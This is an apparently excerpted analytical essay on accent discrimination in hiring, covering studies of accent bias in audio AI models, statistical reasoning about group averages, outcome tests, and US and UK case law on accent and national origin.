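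The researchers also ran a check with 52 human speakers, about ten per accent if the groups were equal. Most of the experiments with human evaluators used fewer voices, but 52 is still not many. If the average scores of speakers with the same accent have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a real 0.3-point gap between two accents would be statistically significant only a little over half the time.

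The four models did not include Gemini 3.5 Flash, which *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) had used in August to judge computer-generated speech. Newer models may treat accents more equally, but better speech recognition alone would not bring this about, because the models in the Washington study already recognised the words.

### Small differences in candidate reviews

An experiment on 12 other models seems more reassuring. In *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave audio models real recordings of people reading English aloud and set the models five tasks. In one, the model played a senior HR manager and wrote a short review of a job candidate's competence, interaction style, cultural fit and appropriate pay. In another, it suggested hobbies the speaker might enjoy. A second LLM then reduced each reply to labels, such as "entry-level" or "standard" pay. A human checker agreed with 97% of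 the labels.

The measure, called nTVD, compares how often each accent group receives each label. Suppose a model calls 80% of Korean speakers and 60% of Arabic speakers "solid", and the rest "novice". The average across the two groups is 70% solid and 30% novice, so 10% of each group's labels would have to change to match it. Dividing that 10% by 50%, the largest value possible with two groups, and multiplying by 100 gives an nTVD of 20. A score of 0 means every group received the same mix of labels, and 100 means no two groups had a label in common.

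Lin and colleagues used recordings from the Speech Accent Archive, in which 406 people read the same paragraph, and L2-ARCTIC, in which 24 people read the same 400 sentences. The table shows the average nTVD across the 12 models and, in brackets, how many showed a statistically significant difference between accents.

| Task | Speech Accent Archive | L2-ARCTIC |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hobbies | 12.29 (6) | 8.25 (7) |
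| Profiling a luxury shopper | 11.72 (3) | 6.28 (8) |
| Writing a story | 9.94 (6) | 6.02 (7) |
| Casting an actor | 8.25 (3) | 4.63 (9) |
| Reviewing a job candidate | 2.31 (1) | 1.97 (7) |

With six accents, a score of 1.97 means that on average about 1.6% of the labels for an accent would have to change to match the overall mix, compared with about 7% for hobbies. Part of this difference comes from the measure, because there can be hundreds of hobby labels, and with so many, groups will differ by chance. One of Google's Gemma models scored 16.44 for hobbies on the first collection, which was not statistically significant, while another company's model had a significant score of 5.62.

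On L2-ARCTIC, as many models showed a significant accent difference when reviewing candidates as when suggesting hobbies. The differences in candidate reviews were small. The DeSTA model had the largest on both collections, at 9.47 and 5.05.

### Why the two studies may disagree

The six groups of speakers in VIBE's accent tests had all learned English as a second language, and their first languages included Arabic, Korean and Spanish. No group had a standard American or British accent, so the tests compare foreign accents only with one another. A model that treated all six groups alike but rated them one grade below American speakers would score zero for bias. The Washington study included American and British speakers, so it could detect lower ratings for foreign accents.

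VIBE's scores also have no direction. A score of 5 shows that the reviews differed, but not which accent did worse.

The labels are also coarse, so a model that leans towards 5.1 out of 7 for one speaker and 4.8 for another may describe both as "solid mid-level". Lin and colleagues report that most models gave nearly every candidate middling competence and average pay, and they warn that a low bias score can result from this default rather than from fairness. On the first collection, four models scored exactly 0.00 in candidate reviews. The researchers also dropped any label that appeared fewer than ten times, so if a model had described nine speakers as "exceptional" and all nine were French, the score would not show it.

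The models had little to assess, because the "interview response" was a paragraph or a sentence that everyone read out, much like the passage about ice cream that Taveras and colleagues played to employers. A model asked to judge someone's professional competence from such a passage may well give everyone the same bland review. In a real interview, where answers differ in quality, a model would have more room to give one speaker less credit than another.

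Most of VIBE's models were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), and the only one from a commercial service was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Their size probably doesn't explain the small differences. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine audio models on spoken questions, varying things such as accent, gender and the order of the answer options, and smaller versions of a model tended to give slightly less stable answers than larger ones.

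Models can also differ in ways that have little to do with size. *VoiceBBQ* (2025) tested two models with spoken questions designed to reveal stereotypes. On one set, about race and class together, LLaMA-Omni answered 39% correctly when the questions were asked in an American accent and 63% when they were asked in a British one, even though the questions contained the information needed to answer them. Qwen2-Audio scored about 95% in both accents. On the other sets, neither model's accuracy changed by more than about two percentage points between accents, so the large difference may be a quirk of one set of questions. Still, it suggests that employers can't assume a result for one model applies to another.

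### Models that can't name the accent they respond to

The three audio models tested in *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) could not reliably identify accents, so an employer could not check them for bias by asking whether they noticed an applicant's accent. The study put the same questions to each model in cloned voices with six English accents, producing 2,880 replies. When asked to identify the accent, the models were right 19% of the time, against 17% for guessing, and they answered "mainstream American" in 171 of 180 cases.

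The models' advice still varied in quality by accent. Another LLM compared the replies in pairs without knowing which accent had prompted each one. It judged the replies to Eastern European voices more helpful in 142 comparisons and less helpful in 192. Eighteen human judges also rated the replies to Eastern European and Chinese voices as less helpful than those to American ones. The replies were equally polite to everyone, but the less helpful ones tended to be shorter and vaguer.

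Two of the three models transcribed all six accents about equally well, with error rates between 5.8% and 9.1%. Both made the fewest errors with the Eastern European voices, the group that received the least helpful advice overall. The third model transcribed poorly and sometimes answered the question instead of writing it down. Its error rate was 57% for Eastern European voices, which received its least helpful advice, and 15% for southern British voices, which received its most helpful advice. Transcription errors may therefore explain much of the gap in its advice.

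The researchers used only one male and one female voice for each accent, so they can't separate the effect of an Eastern European accent from that of two particular people. Advice is also a different task from hiring. The experiment is more useful as a warning about measurement, because accent made no significant difference when the judging LLM rated each reply separately from 1 to 5, and the gap emerged only when it had to choose between two replies. An employer who audits a scoring system with a few broad categories could miss a difference in the same way.

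### Adding a CV or a test score

No one appears to have given an AI system an applicant's voice together with a CV or test score and measured how the accent penalty changed. The closest work uses only text. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) had LLMs act as recruiters and propose salaries for 300 résumés. Each résumé had four versions, which changed the name, title and pronouns separately from the adjectives and phrases describing the candidate, to measure how much each set of changes contributed to salary gaps.

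The same design would work with accents and test scores. Researchers could record the contract-and-tort answer in two accents, pair each recording with a legal reasoning score of 82, a score of 50 or no score, and ask the model to rate each applicant's ability. They could repeat this thousands of times without earlier answers affecting later ones, which they could not do with 61 lawyers.

Suppose the model's reading of the Estuary answer is 0.6 points lower on the ten-point scale, but its prior estimate for Estuary speakers is no lower. If the model combines evidence as a rational evaluator would and the interview has a signal weight of 0.5, the gap in estimated ability is 0.3 without a test. Adding the more accurate written test from the earlier examples, with a noise variance of 1, cuts the interview's weight to one-sixth and the gap to 0.1. If the gap stayed at 0.3 after the test score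 was added, the model would be either giving the test too little weight or deducting points for the accent separately from its reading of the answer.

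## When the penalty is rational and when it is discrimination

People who call an accent penalty "rational" may mean that the evaluator's belief about the group is true, that the evaluator gives accent no more weight than it deserves as evidence, or that what accent predicts matters for the job. An employer can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. For example, an accent gap that shrinks by the right amount when evaluators see a test score can still come from a false belief, because false beliefs lose influence at the same rate as true ones. The gap can also come from a true belief about something the job doesn't require.

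### True beliefs, fair weights and relevant skills

Suppose a call-centre manager believes that agents with foreign accents settle 60% of calls at the first attempt, while other agents settle 75%. According to the centre's records, the actual rates are 70% and 75%. The manager is right that there is a difference but thinks it is three times its real size. It is reasonable for the manager to care about settled calls, since settling calls is the job, but the manager could have corrected the estimate by checking the records.

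Suppose a firm is hiring a payroll analyst, whose work is mostly arithmetic. Applicants with a regional accent are on average 1 point worse at maths on the firm's ten-point scale, because fewer of them stayed on at school, and the firm knows this. But each CV already shows the applicant's schooling, and among applicants with the same schooling the difference is only 0.2 points. A recruiter who reads the CV and then takes off a full point for the accent counts the schooling twice. If the applicants also take a maths test with a signal weight of 0.8, an applicant with the accent should lose only (1 − 0.8) × 0.2, or 0.04 points, relative to one without it who has the same schooling and test score. A recruiter who still takes off a full point is right about the average difference but deducts 25 times as much as the evidence justifies.

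A prediction based on accent can also be accurate and carefully weighted but irrelevant to the job. Suppose colleagues ask an analyst with a strong accent to repeat about one sentence in twenty. That would slow down every call in a call centre, but an analyst who mostly sends spreadsheets might lose a minute a day.

It isn't always obvious what counts as relevant. Customers may understand an agent perfectly and still buy less because they dislike the accent. An economist who measures a worker's value by revenue would include that loss, but American and British law generally don't let employers use customers' prejudices as an excuse.

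### Checking beliefs and weights

Comparing the gap that evaluators expect with the real one takes a lot of data. Taveras and colleagues measured the real gap among only 72 workers, although all 522 people they recruited had taken the tests. If half of the 522 had accents and their scores varied as much as those of the 72, using everyone would have cut the standard error of the maths gap from 0.83 questions to about 0.3. Even then, the researchers could easily have missed a gap of 0.33 questions, the size employers expected. They would have needed about 1,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size.

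Few firms have that many applicants, though a large call centre might. A firm also needs a measure of performance that bias can't distort, such as payroll errors or a written test marked without names. Managers' ratings are a poor choice because a manager who underrates accented staff will seem to confirm the recruiters' low expectations.

A firm could check whether its recruiters give accent too much weight by showing applicants' test scores to a random half of them and comparing the accent gap in the two groups' ratings. It would first need to estimate the test's reliability by giving applicants with the same accent two versions of the test and correlating the results. If the correlation is 0.7, recruiters who use the score sensibly should give it a weight of about 0.7 and keep about 30% of the gap found without scores. They could reasonably keep more if the test covers only part of the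 job.

This check also needs a lot of data. If the gap without scores is d = 0.46, the average in interview studies, detecting a drop to half that would take about 590 independent ratings in each of four groups: accented and unaccented applicants, with and without scores. Having each recruiter rate both accents would reduce that number.

A third check is to compare jobs. If evaluators use accent only to judge how well people will understand the speaker, the penalty should almost disappear in jobs that involve little speech. A penalty that remains suggests that they use accent to guess at something else, such as schooling or intelligence, or that they dislike the accent. In Taveras and colleagues' study, employers offered accented workers 3.5% less even for their maths scores.

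A penalty confined to client-facing jobs is harder to interpret, because prejudice can produce it as easily as real difficulty in communicating. An employer who runs this check should write down the speaking each job requires before meeting the applicants. Otherwise the employer can easily decide afterwards that the job depended on speech.

### The outcome test

Researchers can also use an outcome test, which compares how people perform after a firm hires them. The idea goes back to Gary Becker. A firm prejudiced against an accent will demand more from applicants who have it, so the accented applicants it barely accepts should perform better than the others it barely accepts.

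The test is about people at the hiring margin, but researchers usually know only the average performance of everyone a firm hired. Suppose a law firm correctly estimates applicants' ability and hires everyone with an estimate of at least 7.

| Estimated ability | RP applicants | Estuary applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 0 |
| 8 | 20 | 10 |
| 7 | 20 | 30 |

A fair firm that hires everyone in the table will find that its RP trainees average 8 and its Estuary trainees 7.25, a gap that could be mistaken for leniency toward Estuary speakers. If a biased firm requires an 8 from Estuary speakers but only a 7 from RP speakers, both groups of trainees will average 8. Comparing the averages then won't reveal the bias, even though the firm has turned away 30 Estuary speakers who were as good as 20 of the RP speakers it hired.

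Economists call this problem inframarginality, because people well above the margin distort the comparison. Among the applicants the biased firm only just accepted, the RP speakers are worth 7 and the Estuary speakers 8, which shows the double standard. Martin and Marx's test, which compares one group's rejected applicants with the other group's hires, would not detect this firm's bias, because its rejected Estuary applicants average 7 at most and its RP trainees average 8.

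Marginal hires are people whom lenient interviewers accept but strict ones would reject. If a firm assigns applicants to interviewers at random, researchers can sometimes estimate how these hires perform by comparing the trainees whom each kind of interviewer accepted. This works only if lenient and strict interviewers rank applicants in much the same way.

Even at the margin, the test can't distinguish dislike from a false belief, since either can lead a firm to demand more from Estuary speakers. A firm that correctly uses a true group average will pass, because it expects the same performance from everyone it only just accepts. It may still reject an Estuary speaker who has the same test score as a successful RP speaker. If managers underrate Estuary trainees by a point, they will rate the biased firm's marginal Estuary hires at 7, the same as its marginal RP hires.

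### Accent and national origin in American law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It doesn't list accent, but courts accept that an employer who rejects someone for a foreign accent may be discriminating by national origin.

The leading case is *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (1989), a federal appeals ruling from the Ninth Circuit. Manuel Fragante moved from the Philippines to Hawaii at the age of 60 and applied for a clerk's job at the city's motor vehicle office. He scored highest of 721 people on a written exam of word usage, grammar and spelling. The two officials who interviewed him had difficulty understanding him, and he dropped from first to third on the list for two vacancies. They did not consider the exam scores when they made their recommendation.

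The court held that an employer may act on an accent only when it "interferes materially with job performance". A clerk in that office dealt with 200 to 300 people a day, many of them angry, so clear speech was plainly relevant. Even a higher exam score could not have shown whether callers would understand Fragante.

But the evidence about Fragante's speech was thin. One interviewer gave him 3 out of 10 for speech. The other entered no score but noted that he would be difficult to understand over the telephone. Two expert witnesses thought his speech was comprehensible. The trial judge found that the interview lacked clear standards and that the rating sheet was inadequate, but considered these faults irrelevant to the discrimination claim. The appeal court did not reweigh the evidence because it could overturn the trial judge's finding only if it was clearly wrong.

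The Ninth Circuit contrasted Fragante's case with others in which employers had lost. One university had refused to make a man with a noticeable Filipino accent supervisor of a dental laboratory, though his accent didn't affect the work. An Ohio welfare department had denied two posts to a woman with a strong Polish accent whose English was better than that of most Americans. The court also warned that an employer could easily use communication skills as a cover for prejudice, and urged trial judges to look closely when employers give that reason.

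Under guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2016), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, an employer has to show two things to justify a decision based on accent. The job must require effective spoken English, and the person's accent must materially interfere with communicating in it. Evidence could include documented mistakes at work, or the views of several credible people who know both the worker and the job.

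In one example from the EEOC's guidance, an airline needs someone to help stranded passengers in a noisy terminal. It has an applicant with a strong Filipino accent simulate the job, and two experienced interviewers have trouble understanding him. The EEOC would not object if the airline rejected him, but it would object if a school district rejected a teacher for her Lebanese accent when her pupils learn well and other teachers ask for her by name.

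The airline's simulation is closer to the job than Fragante's interview was, but it still relies on interviewers' impressions. Listeners can find an accent tiring and still understand every word. An employer could test whether the accent interferes with communication by having listeners who don't know the applicant write down the flight number and gate they hear, then checking for mistakes.

Courts may not demand evidence of that quality. Mari Matsuda, one of Fragante's lawyers, later argued that judges recognise accent discrimination in principle but defer too much to employers who say an accent interferes with the job. Dimapasoc (2024) argues that this is still true. But employers don't always win. SHRM, an American human resources association, reports that a federal appeals court later let a Nigerian-born employee take a promotion claim to trial. His supervisor had allegedly disparaged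 his accent and moved him out of customer-facing work.

The EEOC's emphasis has since changed, although Title VII itself has not. Paretti and Asghar, writing for the employment law firm Littler, report that the agency updated its national-origin web page on 19 November 2025. The page now has a good deal about employers who prefer foreign workers to Americans, but it still lists accent. The law firm Troutman (2026) reported in August that the EEOC was expected to rescind its 1980 national-origin guidance, partly because the agency no longer agrees with it about English-only rules.

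### Accent and race in British law

Britain's Equality Act doesn't list accent as a protected characteristic. *Equality Act 2010, Section 9* (2010) defines race to include colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins, so a Brazilian accent can be legally connected to race. An Estuary accent usually signals region and class, which the section doesn't mention.

Many employers seem unsure of the law on accent discrimination. Levon and colleagues cite a 2006 CIPD survey in which 76% of employers admitted discriminating by accent, while only 3% thought accent was a protected category. The researchers conclude that employers can legally discriminate by accent. This is broadly right for the two law applicants, but too sweeping for people whose accents reveal a foreign origin.

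In *Carozzi v University of Hertfordshire* (2021), a Brazilian employee complained to the Employment Tribunal that her manager had criticised her accent. The tribunal dismissed her claim of direct discrimination, which requires that the employer treated her worse because of her race. It accepted that the manager's comments were about whether people could understand her. It also rejected her harassment claim because it found that race had not motivated the comments.

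On appeal, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held in *Carozzi v University of Hertfordshire & Anor* (2024) that this was the wrong test for harassment. Unwanted conduct only has to be "related to" race, and a comment about an accent can be related to race even if the speaker has no racial motive. The judge added that not every mention of an accent is harassment, because the comment must also violate the person's dignity or create a hostile or offensive environment.

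The decision helps people who face remarks about their accents more than it helps rejected applicants. An applicant who claims direct discrimination still has to show that race was a reason for the rejection. An applicant can also argue that a rule is indirectly discriminatory, meaning it applies to everyone but puts one racial group at a disadvantage. An employer could defend a requirement for clear spoken English by showing that it is a proportionate way to meet a real need. This would be easier for a call centre than for a payroll department.

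### Why a true average is no excuse

Economists distinguish between employers whose beliefs about a group are right and those whose beliefs are wrong, but the law mostly doesn't. The EEOC's *National Origin Discrimination* lists reasons that don't excuse preferring one national origin to another. They include customer preference and a belief that some groups are more productive, with no exception for beliefs that are correct.

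Los Angeles required its female water and power employees to pay 14.84% more into their pensions than men, because women live longer on average. The average was correct, but many women would die earlier than the average man. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that sex discrimination law protects individuals, so even a true generalisation about a group doesn't justify treating a member worse.

Britain's highest court reached a similar conclusion about race in 2004. British immigration officers at Prague airport were trying to stop people who planned to claim asylum, most of whom were Roma. An observer saw the officers turn away 68 of 78 Roma travellers and 14 of 6,170 others. The judges accepted that officers had good reason to suspect Roma travellers more, but held that it was unlawful to treat their answers with more scepticism because they were Roma.

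A recruiter who trusts an answer less when it comes in a foreign accent is doing something close to that, giving the same signal less weight because of the speaker's group. If the accent matters to the recruiter because it reveals the applicant's national origin, a statistical justification wouldn't excuse the penalty.

The table shows how these rules would probably apply to different reasons for rejecting an applicant.

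| Employer's reason | Economists' description | Foreign accent, US or Britain | Estuary accent, Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test callers misheard this applicant, and the job is on the phone | Accurate judgement of an individual | Lawful | Lawful |
| People with this accent are less able on average, which is true | Accurate statistical discrimination | Unlawful if accent stands for national origin | Usually lawful |
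| People with this accent are less able on average, which is false | Inaccurate statistical discrimination | Unlawful if accent stands for national origin | Usually lawful |
| Clients dislike the accent | Taste-based discrimination by clients | Unlawful if accent stands for national origin | Usually lawful |

### Is it wrong to use a true average?

The law could be mistaken, or could forbid something harmless for practical reasons. The moral case for using true averages is that an employer who ignores information makes worse decisions, hiring some people who can't do the job and passing over others who would have done it well. If RP speakers are 1 point better on average and the recruiter has the weaker test from the law-firm example (w = 0.5), an RP speaker will on average be half a point better than an Estuary speaker with the same score. A recruiter who ignores accent and rates them equally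 will on average underrate the first and overrate the second.

But the gain in accuracy is small. Suppose the two groups in this example are equal in size. The table shows the recruiter's typical error, in points on the ten-point scale, when the recruiter uses accent and when they don't.

| Evidence | Uses accent | Ignores accent |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| Weaker test (w = 0.5) | 1.41 | 1.44 |
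| Better test (w = 0.8) | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Switching to a better test improves accuracy far more than paying attention to accent does. Someone defending the use of group averages could reply that accent is free to observe, while a good test is expensive. A firm that screens 50,000 applicants might value even a 3% reduction in error, and accent would be more informative if the groups differed more. This defense is strongest at the first phone call, when the employer has no test scores, but applicants rejected at that stage have had no chance to show what they can do.

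Opponents of the penalty say that people should be judged as individuals. An Estuary speaker who scores 82 gets a lower rating than an RP speaker with the same score because of how other Estuary speakers have done. The usual answer is that every judgement relies on generalisations. The recruiter trusts a score of 82 only because people who score 82 tend to make good lawyers, though some don't.

The two generalisations still differ. A score reflects something the applicant did and could prepare for, whereas people mostly pick up their accents from other children. Bad luck on one firm's test is also unlikely to recur at the next firm, but the applicant has the same accent at every interview. The claim to individual judgement could mean that employers must look for evidence about the person before relying on averages, when they can get it at a reasonable cost, rather than that they must never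 use averages.

The dissenting judges in the pension case agreed that an employer shouldn't reject a woman for heavy work because women are weaker than men on average, since it could test her strength. But they thought a pension fund should be free to use averages, because no test can show when an individual will die. By that reasoning, the case for using averages in hiring is weak, because employers can test maths, legal reasoning and whether callers understand an applicant.

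### Beliefs that make themselves true

Another objection is that a belief may be accurate only because employers act on it. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury modeled this in 1993. In their model, workers decide whether to train, and employers decide whom to promote after seeing the results of an imperfect test. If employers think that few members of a group have trained, they will discount good results from that group. Training then does less to improve those workers' chances of promotion, so fewer of them train.

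Suppose two groups are equally talented, and promotion is worth £10,000 to a worker. In each group, 10% of people already have the skill, and training costs for the others are spread evenly between nothing and £9,000 per person. Skilled workers pass the test 80% of the time and unskilled ones 40%. A firm gains as much from promoting a skilled worker as it loses from promoting an unskilled one, so it promotes anyone who is more likely than not to be skilled.

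If firms believe that half of RP speakers are skilled, they will promote those who pass, because two-thirds of them have the skill. Training raises a worker's chance of promotion by 40 percentage points, which is worth £4,000. The 40% of the group who can train for less than that do so. With the 10% who already had the skill, half the group is skilled, as the firms believed.

If firms believe that only 10% of Estuary speakers are skilled, a worker who passes still has only an 18% chance of being skilled. Firms promote none of them, so training is worth nothing to these workers and nobody pays for it. The 10% figure is also correct. An employer's believed gap would match the measured gap exactly, so it would pass the first check described above, even though the two groups began with the same talents.

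Competition won't necessarily correct this, because no firm is making a mistake. A single firm that promoted Estuary speakers who passed would lose money on most of them, and it might have too few vacancies to persuade many people to train. Each employer is only responding to the facts, even though employers together produced them.

Defenders of judging applicants by group averages have two good replies. First, a model shows only what could happen. Dollmann and colleagues found mixed evidence that young people with foreign accents steer themselves away from certain jobs, and some skill differences between accent groups must have other causes, such as poor schools. Second, forcing employers to ignore the average may not break the cycle. Coate and Loury showed that if a quota leads employers to promote members of the group on weak evidence, those workers may again see little reason to train,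 and employers may keep their low opinion of them.

Better evidence avoids that problem. Suppose the firms replace their test with one that 95% of skilled workers and only 10% of unskilled workers pass. Even if firms still believe that 10% of Estuary speakers are skilled, they will now put the chance that an Estuary speaker who passes is skilled at 51%, which is enough for promotion. Training becomes worthwhile, so more Estuary speakers train and the firms' belief stops being true.
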